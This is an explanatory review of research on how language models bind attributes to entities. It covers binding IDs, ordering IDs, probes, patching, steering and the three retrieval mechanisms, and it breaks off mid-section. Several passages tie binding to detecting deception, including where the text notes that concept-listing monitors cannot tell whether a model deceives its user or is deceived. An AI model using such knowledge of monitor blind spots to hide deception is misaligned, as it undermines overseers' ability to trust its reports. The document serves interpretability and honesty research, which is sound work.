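# Variable binding in neural networks and what it can show about a model's honesty

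## What binding is and how it is studied

In the study of neural networks, binding means representing which attribute, role or statement belongs to which entity. For example, to answer a question about either person in "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", a language model needs to represent which person has which job, as well as the names and jobs themselves. With only the names and jobs, it would have to guess who does what, because "Greg is a physicist. Laura is a nurse." contains the same ones.

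The binding problem arises whenever a model has to reason about two or more objects of the same kind, according to *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023). In their standard example, Alice lives in the capital of France, Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model is asked which city Bob lives in. The model learned in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, and that fact is stored in its weights, the numbers that training fixed. But it has to get the pairing of Bob with Thailand from the passage. Weights do not change while a model reads, so this pairing has to be in the activations, the numbers the network computes afresh for each input. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) illustrates binding with boxes of fruit, where the model must find the banana in box B before it can answer a question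 about the fruit's colour.

The pairing can also matter for detecting deception. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Bag of Concepts?* that a model planning to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user planning to deceive the model, and that the two cases differ only in who deceives whom. A monitoring tool that listed only the concepts active inside a model would produce the same list for both.

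### The binding problem in brains and perception

Brain researchers encountered this problem first. In *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function* (1981), von der Malsburg argued that the conventional theory, in which particular cells stand for particular things, had problems that came from one deficiency. It had no way to express relations between active cells, such as which ones represent parts of the same object. He proposed that correlations in the fine timing of the cells' signals mark what belongs together. Researchers still disagree about whether brains bind this way.

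The psychologist Anne Treisman came to the same problem by studying perception. In *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography*, Treisman (2014) recalls asking how a person who sees a red X and a green O could know that the X is the red one if one system in the brain registers colours and another independently registers shapes. Her answer was that attention moves from place to place and joins whatever features it finds at each. This led to a testable prediction that people should see the right features in the wrong combinations if something overloaded their attention.

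Treisman and her assistant Hilary Schmidt flashed cards showing a row of three coloured letters with a black digit at each end. Observers had to report the digits first, which kept them from concentrating on any one letter, and then name whatever coloured letters they had seen. On about a third of the trials, they reported a letter from the card in the colour of another letter. These errors became known as illusory conjunctions. Treisman and Schmidt's *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects* (1982, reprinted 2012) gives the everyday example of someone who looks at a red rose with green leaves in a grey vase and sees a green rose, a red vase and grey leaves.

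A wrong colour might be a guess, so the experimenters counted how often people reported a colour or shape that was nowhere on the card and subtracted this baseline. Wrong pairings still remained on a quarter of the trials. Treisman was convinced that people were seeing these combinations, and not just misremembering, because about half the observers at some point reported coloured digits, although she had correctly told them that the digits would always be black.

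The same reasoning applies to language models. If a passage says Greg is a nurse and Laura has another job, a model that calls Laura a nurse has given her Greg's attribute, which is misbinding. Calling her a dentist, a job the passage doesn't mention, would be a different mistake. But if the passage mentions only two jobs, a model guessing between them at random would also answer "nurse" half the time, so the experimenter still needs a baseline.

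### How a transformer moves information between words

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 64 of them in Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and neither block overwrites the vector it receives. It computes something and adds the result. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying and altering the insides of language models, and leaving out some rescaling steps, layer *l* does this:

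$$x^{l,\mathrm{mid}} = x^{l} + \mathrm{Attention}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\mathrm{mid}} + \mathrm{FeedForward}(x^{l,\mathrm{mid}})$$

The running total at each token's position is called the residual stream. Because the blocks only add to it, one vector can hold several pieces of information added together, and a researcher can try to add or subtract one piece without changing the others.

The feed-forward block works on each position separately. Information gets from one position to another only through attention, which in a transformer is the name of a calculation and has little to do with what Treisman meant by the word. An attention block consists of many heads. Each head computes three vectors from the residual stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. At position *i* it compares the query with the key at each position *j* up to and including *i*, and converts the results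 into weights that add up to one:

$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The head then mixes the values in those proportions and, after one more linear step, adds the mixture to the residual stream at *i*. Queries and keys thus determine where information comes from, and values determine what arrives.

If an attention head's query at the token "nurse" matches the key at "Greg", the value from "Greg" enters the residual stream at "nurse". From that layer on, the position carries information about both Greg and nursing. A mask blocks attention to later tokens, so nothing at the position of "Greg" can depend on which job follows. The tokens of a question at the end of the passage can attend to everything before them.

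The simplest way a transformer could bind a person to a job is by copying the name onto the job. Much of the research has found a less direct method, in which the entity and its attribute carry a shared internal tag. Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, observes that image-reading models have no component designed to bind features to objects, and that attention layers trained on text do the binding instead. Text-only models have no such component either, so any binding they do is a product of training, and researchers have to find out how it works.

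Binding sometimes fails. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave models the text "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." and tested whether they could complete a statement of who prepares or consumes what. Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance, and much larger open models regularly got it wrong. Most models were close to perfect when each fact was in its own sentence, so the difficulty was not in the vocabulary or the facts. Bogdan and Lindsey think that the original sentence structure leads the model to store two pairings at one token, "food". In support of this, accuracy also rose substantially when the object came first ("Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob"), which lets the model store each person's pairing at a separate token. Two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded most consistently.

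### Reading activations with probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read information from a model's activations. To build one for jobs, a researcher runs the model on many sentences about nurses and physicists, records the residual stream at a chosen position in each, and fits weights that separate the "nurse" vectors from the "physicist" vectors. Training the probe doesn't change the model. If the probe correctly classifies sentences outside its training set, the activations at that position contained information about the job.

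Bogdan and Lindsey did this on a larger scale. They wrote 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters, with four sentences about each. Every description implied one of 15 traits, such as bravery or patience. A probe made of several linear classifiers could use Qwen3-32B's activations at the full stops to identify the current character's trait almost without error, and the previous character's trait with high accuracy.

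Both high and middling probe scores, however, need a comparison. Dawlah and colleagues trained probes on sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, to identify which of the two did something to the other. With the full residual stream at the end of the sentence, the probes were right about 98% of the time in three open models of 12 to 27 billion parameters, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers were mainly interested in a small part of the stream that translates readily into words, which others had proposed using for monitoring. Probes on that part scored between 57% and 59%, which is above chance but no better than the 59% to 64% scored by probes on a randomly chosen part of the same size.

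The 98% accuracy fell to 28%, far worse than guessing, when the researchers trained a probe at the same position on two of the pairs and tested it on a third. They attribute the reversal to the probing set-up, but it still means that the near-perfect probe had learned something tied to the particular words rather than a general marker for whoever performs the action. Probes at the token of the person in question did carry over to new pairs, with a modest accuracy of 59% to 64%.

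### Changing activations with patching and steering

Activation patching goes further by changing the model's activations. The researcher runs the model on "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." and then on "Tom is a dentist. Ruth is a pilot." They then rerun the first text, replacing the activations at "nurse" with those saved from "dentist", and ask what Greg's job is. If the model now answers "dentist", the answer depends on what is stored at that position. Feng and Steinhardt ran this experiment with people and countries on LLaMA-30B, an older open model. Replacing the first country's activations changed the answer about the first person to the new country but didn't change the answer about the second person. They held the activations at later names and countries fixed during the swap, so that changes there could not account for the effect.

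In steering, the researcher adds a chosen vector to the activations instead of copying a whole set of them. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a simple version for texts with two entity-attribute pairs. It takes the residual stream at the entity in the question and averages it over many prompts that ask about the first pair, then separately over many that ask about the second. Then, for a question about the first entity, it subtracts the first average and adds the second. The intervention succeeds if the model outputs the other entity's attribute, such as "physicist" when asked about Greg. The averages come from one half of the entities and the tests use the other half, so a changed answer cannot be due to the names.

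Steering can change a model's activations more selectively than patching. Bogdan and Lindsey used it to study how Qwen3-32B detects that two neighbouring characters have opposite traits. In a text where Alice is tall and Bob is cool, they needed to change, at Bob's trait, only the information that the previous character is tall. Patching from a text with an uncool Alice would also have copied the model's conclusion that the two traits conflict. They instead subtracted the direction for "the previous character is tall" and added the one for "the previous character is uncool", which moved the model towards reporting a conflict.

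Any strong push may disturb a model, so a steering result means little without a control of equal strength. When Dawlah and colleagues pushed Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open model from Google, along a direction fitted to a person's role, their measure of binding changed by −0.18 at the highest strength. Pushing along the direction for somebody who was not in the sentence changed it by −0.22, so the effect did not depend on who was bound to which role. The model may still use the role information, since the edits may have been too weak to show it. In a separate check, the team tried to turn one person into another with the same kind of edit and failed on all three models.

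### Information that is present and information that matters

A probe shows that information is present, in the sense that a classifier can extract it. But as Zhang and colleagues write, "Decodability is not causality", and only an intervention tests whether the model's own later layers extract that information.

A model can carry readable information and use it to answer one question but not another. The clearest demonstration for binding comes from Bogdan and Lindsey, who could read a character's traits from the next character's tokens as well as from the character's own. In one example, Alice is followed by Bob in a list, and the model is asked whether anyone in the list is tall. Patching in Alice's tokens from a text where she is tall pushes the model towards "yes". Patching in Bob's tokens from the same text has almost no effect, although Alice's trait can be read there too. But when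 the model has to say who came after Alice, patching the information about her on Bob's tokens does change the answer. An experiment showing that a model uses information for one question therefore doesn't show that it uses the same information for another.

Binding matters for judging honesty because a wrong answer can have different causes. Suppose a model reads that Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist, then answers "yes" when asked "Is Laura a nurse?" This is a false affirmation, a confident yes to a proposition that the input shows to be false. We cannot tell from the answer alone what went wrong. The model may have failed to bind Laura to "physicist" (misperception), bound them but retrieved Greg's job (retrieval failure), or retrieved the right job but affirmed the wrong one (misreport). Only a misreport could be a lie, and only if the model gave the answer to make the hearer believe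 it. Finding "physicist" at Laura's position with a probe does not settle which error occurred, because the model may not have used that information to answer.

The example raises the questions of whether binding failures explain why models confidently affirm false things, and whether researchers can use internal bindings to distinguish a model that got Laura's job wrong from one that has it right but says otherwise. Most of the evidence on either question comes from short artificial texts and open models of up to about 70 billion parameters, because probes and patches require access to activations, which outsiders can rarely get for closed models. The sentence about food and drinks is a reason to be careful about extending the results to larger models, because the closed models that handled it correctly may bind in a way that the open ones do not.

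## The tags that tie an attribute to an entity

Most research on binding in language models starts from a 2023 proposal by Feng and Steinhardt. They suggested that a model attaches an internal tag, which they call a binding ID, to each entity in a text and a matching tag to that entity's attribute. In "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", Greg and "nurse" would carry one tag, and Laura and "physicist" another. To answer a question about Greg's job, the model would retrieve the job whose tag matches his. The tags contain nothing about Greg or nursing, so the first pair in a passage about people and countries would get the same tag as Greg and "nurse".

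Number the pairs from zero, let $e_k$ and $a_k$ be the entity and attribute of pair *k*, and let $Z$ be the residual stream at a token, taken over all layers. In its simplest form the proposal is that the model adds two vectors at each of these tokens:

$$Z_{E_k} = f_E(e_k) + b_E(k), \qquad Z_{A_k} = f_A(a_k) + b_A(k)$$

The *f* vectors represent content (which name, which job) and the *b* vectors are the tags. An entity's tag and its attribute's tag don't have to be identical, as long as the model can match them.

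### A worked example

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show how the tags work. In this example, the first number represents the content and the second represents the tag. The name and job in each pair share a tag, which is 1 for the first pair and −1 for the second.

| Token | Content | Tag | Stored vector | After swapping the jobs' tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
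| Greg | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| nurse | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Laura | (5, 0) | (0, −1) | (5, −1) | (5, −1) |
| physicist | (7, 0) | (0, −1) | (7, −1) | (7, 1) |

Suppose the model scores each job by multiplying the job's tag number by the tag number of the person in the question, which is roughly what an attention head does when it compares a query with a key. For Greg, "nurse" scores 1 × 1 = 1 and "physicist" scores 1 × (−1) = −1, so the model answers "nurse".

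If we now subtract 2 from the second number at "nurse" and add 2 to the second number at "physicist", the first numbers don't change, so a probe for jobs would still find "nurse" in the first sentence and "physicist" in the second. But for Greg, "nurse" now scores −1 and "physicist" scores 1, so the model outputs that Greg is the physicist. Swapping the names' tags as well would restore the right answer, because Greg and "nurse" would both have the tag −1. If every tag were 0, both jobs would score 0, and the scores would give the model no basis for choosing between them.

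### Exchanging contents and moving positions

If a tag identifies only the number of the pair, the activations at "France" in one passage should work in the same-numbered pair of any other passage. Feng and Steinhardt call this property factorizability. They tested it in their patching experiment on LLaMA-30B, where two people live in the capitals of two countries, and the model assigned the imported country to the first person. The imported activations came from a passage about somebody else, so this result counts against the simplest idea about binding, that a model copies each name onto the attribute. If it did, the activations would have carried the other person's name, and the model would have found no match when asked about the first person.

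Replacing the name's activations worked the same way. When the researchers replaced both the name and the country, the model answered correctly about the new person. It spread its probability about evenly over the candidate answers when asked about the old person, whose name was no longer in the activations.

A model could also find the right country by its location, for example by looking just after the person's name. If it uses tags instead, moving the activations around should not change the answer, a property called position independence. Experimenters can test this in LLaMA models by changing where an activation appears to be without changing the activation itself. This is possible because these models supply each token's position to the attention calculation at every layer instead of adding it to the residual stream.

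Feng and Steinhardt moved the two names past each other one token at a time until they had traded places. If location determined the pairing, the model should then have given each person the other's city, but its probabilities hardly changed. When they moved the two countries the same way, probability shifted slightly and gradually toward whichever country appeared later, no matter whom the question was about. They treat this as a bias and correct for it in scoring by comparing each answer's log-probability with a median over many questions. That seems reasonable, since a preference that is the same for both people can't help the model tell them apart. Without the correction, though, the bias could still lead the model to a wrong answer even with all the tags in place.

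### Swapping only the tags

Neither test changes a tag while leaving the content alone. To do that, the researchers needed the tags themselves, and they could estimate only the difference between two of them. They sampled 500 passages and took the average difference between the activations at the second country and those at the first:

$$\Delta_A = b_A(1) - b_A(0) \approx \mathrm{mean}(Z_{A_1}) - \mathrm{mean}(Z_{A_0})$$

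Because the countries vary at random, their contents cancel out and the difference between the tags remains. Adding $\Delta_A$ at the first country and subtracting it at the second performs the swap from the worked example. The same procedure gives $\Delta_E$ for the names. The results for LLaMA-30B, scored against the facts stated in the passage, were as follows.

| Tags swapped | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
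|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| Names | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Accuracy near zero means that the model consistently gave the other person's city. If the edits had only damaged the activations, the model would have guessed and been right about half the time. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy between 97% and 100%.

Swapping the tags also affected further reasoning. In a harder version of the task, given to LLaMA-65B, the question included facts such as that the person living in Paris likes tan, and the model had to name the colour each person liked. Swapping either set of tags lowered accuracy from 73–79% to 24–28%, and swapping both brought it back to 71–77%.

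Tags don't seem to come from a fixed list. In LLaMA-13B, Feng and Steinhardt erased the difference between two pairs' tags, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then added new tags made by combining known differences in various proportions. The model could use the new tags if they were far enough apart, but it confused the pairs when the tags were close. If the same holds for tags a model produces itself, misbinding is a matter of degree, and pairs with similar tags are most at risk.

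Tags from one kind of text also worked in another. In passages about three people and three capitals, where guessing gives 33% accuracy, the researchers replaced the tag differences with ones from other tasks. Differences from passages about favourite foods gave 80%, and those from passages about coloured shapes gave 71%, while random differences gave 31%. Differences from sentences of the form "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively", which list all the entities before any attribute, gave 87%. This was close to the 88% from the original passages, so the tags don't depend on each person and country sharing a clause. Feng and Steinhardt found tags in every sufficiently large model they tested from the LLaMA family and from Pythia, another open family, and swaps worked more reliably as models grew.

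They also found an exception in a multiple-choice task. A model first read a list that assigned letters to the options "Positive" and "Negative", then had to classify a film review. LLaMA-30B could not do this, so they used Tulu-13B, a model tuned to follow instructions. They copied in activations from the ends of the option words in another list, which had the same words in the same order but with the letters exchanged. This almost completely changed which letter the model gave. If those activations had held only an option and a tag, the copying would have made no difference, because both were the same in the two lists. The model must have stored the letter directly with the option. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes a later argument that models may handle multiple choice through an option's place in the list after all.

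Differences between tags also do not show how an entity's tag relates geometrically to its attribute's tag. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024) describes a later method that uses second derivatives to find the binding subspace.

### Tags as order of mention

In all of these capital-city passages, the first person went with the first country, so the country in the first pair was always the one mentioned first. $\Delta_A$ was therefore, by construction, the average difference between countries mentioned second and countries mentioned first. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, argue that the tag mostly encodes order, and they call this information the ordering ID.

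The researchers wrote texts that put seven objects in seven boxes ("The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M" and so on) and ended with an incomplete statement such as "Box Z contains the". They recorded the residual stream at the box's letter in this last statement across 1,000 texts. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the vectors for the boxes lined up along one direction in the order the boxes were mentioned, regardless of their letters.

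To find out whether the model used this direction, Dai and colleagues pushed the activation for the first box along it in equal steps. After one step the model completed "Box Z contains the" with "stone", the second object, and after two steps with "map", the third. The steps did not always line up with the list, and in this example a third step gave "map" again instead of "coat". On average, though, each object's score peaked at roughly the number of steps that matched its place in the list. Adding the average difference between later boxes and the first box had similar effects:

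$$x' = x + \alpha B^{\top}\left(\mathrm{mean}(Bx_i) - \mathrm{mean}(Bx_0)\right)$$

*x* is the activation at the first box, and $x_i$ stands for activations at boxes with *i* others before them. *B* keeps only the few directions that the analysis found, $B^{\top}$ converts the result back to the full space, and α sets the strength. The pattern held in models from the Llama, Qwen and Pythia families with about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

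The model tracked the order in which boxes were mentioned, something like "third box", rather than their position in the text, such as "twentieth word". In one control, the researchers put filler such as "I will find out that" at the start, which moved every box later in the text. The length of the filler had almost no correlation with where the boxes fell along the direction. In another control, they repeated one statement as padding so that boxes with different places in the list ended up at the same token position, and the direction still sorted them by order.

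Dai and colleagues ran a further control whose result is harder to reconcile with the name "binding ID". They rewrote the texts to remove any stated relation between objects and boxes. In one such text, someone sees an apple, Box E is somewhere else, and the bell and Box F are scattered around. An object's place along the direction correlated strongly with its box's place in the original texts, and only slightly less strongly in the rewritten ones. The apple and Box E can apparently have matching tags just because each came first in its category. Matching tags therefore don't show that the model has represented a relation between the two things.

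These results are compatible with position independence. Feng and Steinhardt moved activations only after the model had computed them and assigned the tags. Their test shows that the model doesn't rely on location when it looks up an answer, but a model that assigned every tag by counting could also pass.

Dai and colleagues edited activations only in the final statement, so their experiments don't show how order gets into the activations at the original mentions. The copy of the order that is easiest to read also may not be the one the model uses. In *Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*, the blogger jackransome trained probes on Qwen3-14B that read the order of people's names from the name tokens with 98% accuracy, but swapping the directions the probes found changed none of the model's answers. The blogger then trained a new set of directions specifically to change the answers,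 and swapping those flipped 86% of them. The post is unfinished, and its author calls the results preliminary.

### How tags emerge in training

Nobody designs tags into a language model, so training must produce them. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* reports experiments on which conditions matter. The researchers trained small networks from scratch, including transformers the size of GPT-2 Small, on sequences structured like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall". The tokens were arbitrary and paired differently each time, so the networks could not learn in advance which attribute went with which entity.

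Researchers tested for tags by steering the activations at the last token, which names the entity being asked about. They swapped the average activation for one entity-attribute pair with the average for the other. The flip rate, the share of cases in which the network then gave the other entity's attribute, reached 100% in a standard transformer.

The flip rate depended strongly on the variety of the training data. It was 23% with a vocabulary of only five tokens, but at or near 100% with every larger vocabulary. It was also 100% when any token could serve as an entity in one sequence and an attribute in another, but fell to 44% when each token had only one of these roles throughout training. The researchers had expected this kind of result, because varied data make shortcuts based on particular tokens less useful.

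Architecture mattered much less. A plain multilayer network without attention also had a flip rate of 100%, so a network does not need attention to develop something that behaves like a tag.

These rates don't reliably predict what happens in large models. Ordinary text resembles the fixed-role condition, since a name like "Greg" is rarely used as a job title, yet the tag swaps in LLaMA-30B worked almost perfectly on this kind of text. Pretraining data vary in many ways that the small task doesn't.

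In a related task from the same team, a network saw three tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB and had to complete a new sequence in the same pattern. The team changed the network's internal representation of the pattern and measured how often its answer changed to match. The answer almost never changed in networks trained on 200 distinct examples, and always did in those trained on 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, it changed 5% of the time in networks that had learned two patterns and 95% of the time in those that had learned ten.

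The networks with a 5% flip rate still completed new sequences correctly. They had found another solution, probably one based on statistics about individual tokens, and developed the symbolic one only after much longer training. Correct answers alone are thus weak evidence that a model uses an abstract representation. Surprisingly, with a vocabulary of 50, a two-layer network had a flip rate of 96% when it mastered the task, while the twelve-layer network had a rate of 0% when it did. The researchers think the smaller network lacked the capacity for the statistical solution.

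It is less clear whether the mechanism that emerged on the binding task is an abstract tag. In a patching experiment, the researchers compared two sequences that contained the same pairs in opposite orders and asked about the same entity, so the correct answer was the same for both. When they copied the outputs of two first-layer attention heads from the first run into the second, the network shifted towards the wrong attribute, which occupied the slot where the correct one had been in the first run. This shows that the heads carried information about the slot. Since each slot in this task always covers the same two token positions, the experiment can't distinguish a tag from a position, or even from the order that Dai and colleagues found.

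### An abstract symbol or a place in a list

If tags are abstract symbols, a model can give any tag to any pair and reassign it as needed. Tags that are counts instead follow order of mention, and binding then works because an entity and its attribute usually appear in corresponding places in a text.

Some evidence shows that models can redirect a lookup from one tag to another. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, used texts that put a rabbit in Box R and a sock in Box S, then gave the instruction to swap the two boxes' items. A model might rewrite its stored pairs straight away, or it might leave them alone and look up Box S's tag when asked about Box R. Patching experiments on four Gemma and Llama models of 3 to 12 billion parameters favoured the second explanation. Information about the sock reached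 the answer directly from where the text first mentioned it, and information about the boxes had its main effect after the swap instruction, most strongly just before the answer.

This makes the tag resemble a pointer, which a program can redirect without moving the data. But the tag could equally well be a count, since the model could replace "first" with "second". The result also makes it harder to check a model's answers against its tags. If Oh and Demberg are right, the activations at the original sentences still pair Box R with the rabbit after the swap, although the model correctly answers "sock".

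*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) tested more directly whether the index is merely positional. They used longer texts in which each person had several attributes, such as a city of birth and a city of residence. In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the activations at the attributes formed a rough grid, with one direction for the person's number and another for the relation's number. They then changed the order in which the texts gave the second and third people's attributes. A method fitted to these shuffled texts could still predict the numbers in the original texts fairly well, with an R² of about 0.8, where 1 would be perfect. The relation's number therefore depended on when the text first introduced that relation, not only on the order of words in the current sentence.

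Meaning also affected an attribute's place in the grid. Attributes that followed similar relations, such as hating one job and disliking another, had similar places, which a pure count would not produce. But the shuffled texts still introduced the people in the same order, so the person's number may be only a count. The texts were also synthetic, though another language model had paraphrased some of them to sound more natural.

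A simple count would have trouble with long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (*Mixing Mechanisms*, 2025) found that retrieval by position becomes unreliable in the middle of a list of 20 groups, where models also rely on other cues. In Qwen3-14B, jackransome found that the representation of each person's number at the end of the question shifted with how many people the text mentioned, so it may not be a plain count even in short lists.

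Texts in which order and pairing don't match are the clearest way to separate the two possibilities. Dai and colleagues included some in their 2024 experiments, with the first three objects in the first box and the fourth in the second. Objects still tended to lie closer to their own boxes along the order direction than to other boxes, as one would expect if tags follow the pairing and not just the count. But these measurements came from statements at the end of the text, when the model had already read everything and could have looked up the box. They don't show whether the model tags the fourth object as "fourth" or as belonging to the second box when it first reads about that object.

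## How a model finds the bound attribute when asked

A language model produces its answer at the last token of the input, so any information it needs from the text must reach that position through attention. Gur-Arieh and colleagues traced part of this route in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. They gave it texts describing objects in boxes, asked questions such as "Which box is the medicine in?", and blocked attention between chosen positions. When the last token could not attend to "medicine" in the question, accuracy fell from 98% to 37%. When they also stopped the token after "medicine" from attending to it, so that this token could not pass the information on, accuracy fell to 6%.

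Most of what the last token needs therefore comes through the word the question asks about. Up to about layer 18, the last token holds information about where to find the answer, and just after that it holds the answer. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, found a similar progression in other open models, where the last token carried the name in the question, then the position of the relevant fact in the text, and then the answer.

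### Three retrieval mechanisms

Suppose a model reads a list of what four people love, ending with "Tim loves tea", and is then asked what Tim loves. The last token could hold the number of Tim's group, "fourth", and the model would then take the attribute from the fourth group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this the positional mechanism. It uses the order information that binding tags seem to contain. In their lexical mechanism, the last token holds the word "Tim", and the model takes the attribute from the group that contains that word. In their reflexive mechanism, the last token holds a pointer to "tea" itself, which the model follows back to that word in the text.

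The reflexive mechanism solves a problem with questions like "Who loves tea?", where the answer comes before the queried word. Attention only reaches backwards, so the position of "Tim" can't hold information about the tea that comes after it, but the position of "tea" can hold a pointer back to "Tim". The word "tea" in the question picks up this pointer and passes it on to the last token. Consistent with this, accuracy on these questions fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the question's word from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after it. When the answer came after the queried word, accuracy stayed at 90% even when they blocked the question's word from attending to any of the listed items, so the word itself was enough.

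In an ordinary text, all three mechanisms give the same answer. To tell them apart, the researchers ran a model on two texts and copied the activations at the last token from one run into the other. They chose the texts so that each mechanism would give a different answer.

| Group | Text the model is answering | Text the activations come from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
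| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

If the copying has no effect, the model answers "tea". If the copied activations hold a position, it is "second", because Ann is second in the text they come from, so the model should answer "jam". If they hold the word "Ann", the model should answer "ale", which is what Ann loves in the text it is asked about. If they hold a pointer to "pie", it should answer "pie".

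An answer of "pie" could also mean that the model had found its answer before the copying, and that the researchers had copied the word itself. They checked this by copying from a text in which Ann loves cod, a word missing from the text the model was answering about. Copying at the usual layer did not make the model answer "cod", but copying one layer later did. The activations at the usual layer must therefore have held a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the text the model was answering about. Since the model did answer "cod" after the later copy, the results also rule out a mechanism that blocks words missing from the text.

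### How the mechanisms share the work

The experiments tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did a task about objects in boxes and another about who played which music on which instrument. Two of the smaller models did eight more tasks, on subjects ranging from laboratory experiments to entries in a Python dictionary. The main tests used lists of 20 groups.

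When the copied position was at the start or end of the list, the models followed it almost exclusively. In the middle, the positional mechanism accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's answers. Many other answers fitted none of the three mechanisms exactly, but they clustered around the group that the copied position indicated. The positional signal had blurred, so that "tenth" might come out as "ninth" or "eleventh". It blurred less in shorter lists, even when the researchers padded them with filler to the length of the 20-group lists, so the cause is mainly the number of groups, not the length of the text.

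In the middle of a list, the models relied more on the lexical and reflexive mechanisms, which pick out a single group sharply. They mostly used the reflexive mechanism when the answer was the first item in its group and the lexical one when it was the last, which fits the fact that a token can't attend to later tokens.

To test whether the three mechanisms together explain what a model does, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a formula for the score of each candidate answer. Let the copied activations indicate position $i_P$, a word in group $i_L$ and a pointer to group $i_R$. The candidate in group *i* then scores

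$$Y_i = w_{\mathrm{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\mathrm{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\mathrm{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

The positional term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, and its width σ depends on the place in the list. The lexical and reflexive terms each add a weight to only one group. The researchers fitted the formula to part of their data from Gemma-2-2B on the music task and compared its predicted probabilities with the model's on the rest. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the formula scored 0.95. A formula that always picks the group at the indicated position scored 0.44, below the 0.5 for treating all groups as equally likely.

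These scores come from runs in which the researchers made the three mechanisms disagree. In ordinary text the mechanisms agree, and when the researchers pointed the positional mechanism and one of the others at the same group, Gemma-2-2B consistently gave that group's answer. A model with an intact lexical or reflexive signal can therefore still answer correctly when its positional signal is blurred.

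Zhou offers a geometric explanation for the blurring. In lists of four facts, Zhou measured the average change in the last token's activations when the question switched from one fact to another. Adding the average change for "first to second" to a question about the first fact of a list with new names and contents often made the model answer with the second fact. Over all pairs of places, this method worked in 84% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 54% in Gemma-3-4B and 36% in Llama-3.1-8B. Random vectors of the same length almost never worked. In lists of up to eight facts, the activations for later places were closer together, and the method worked less often when the target place's activations were close to those of other places.

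The models tracked the order of facts rather than the order of names. In the text "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear.", Carol is the third person named but belongs to the second fact. When the models were asked about texts like this, their activations were closer to the average for the right fact than to the average for the name's position in at least 96% of cases.

Zhou concludes that models represent the fact they are asked about by its order of mention and not by the name in the question, which may be too strong. Averaging over lists with different names cancels out any signal specific to a name, so the averages could not have revealed one. Among lists that used the same names, knowing the name added little to what order already explained, but these lists had only four facts, and order works best in short lists.

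The balance between the mechanisms also depends on the model's design. The nine models above supply token positions to attention in the same way at every layer, while many newer models vary the method between layers or leave positions out of some layers. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the copying experiment on 13 models of the older design and nine of the newer. Among answers that fitted one of the three mechanisms, the positional mechanism had the largest share in all 13 models of the older design, reaching 65% in Qwen2.5-72B. In all nine newer models, including versions of Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the lexical or reflexive mechanism had the largest share, and the positional share was as low as 22%.

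Those models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models that other researchers had trained to differ only in the design of their attention layers. Restricting position information to layers that see only nearby text lowered the ratio of positional to other answers from 0.30 to 0.14. The accuracy of a linear probe for an item's place in the list also fell from 95% to 83%, while that of a probe for the object paired with each box stayed at about 99%. Findings about order of mention in Llama 3.1 or Qwen2.5 may therefore apply only weakly to newer designs.

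### Order and words inside an attention head

These experiments changed all the activations at the last token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks inside the attention heads that do the matching in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. A head compares a query with a key and produces a single number, but we can't tell from that number whether the two matched on order or on a word.

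To isolate order, the researchers always asked about the same object but shuffled its place in the list. They took the head's query *q* at the last token, the key $k^+$ of the box whose place matched the object's, and the keys $k^-$ of boxes in other places, and computed

$$\Delta C = \mathrm{mean}\left(q\,{k^+}^{\top}\right) - \mathrm{mean}\left(q\,{k^-}^{\top}\right)$$

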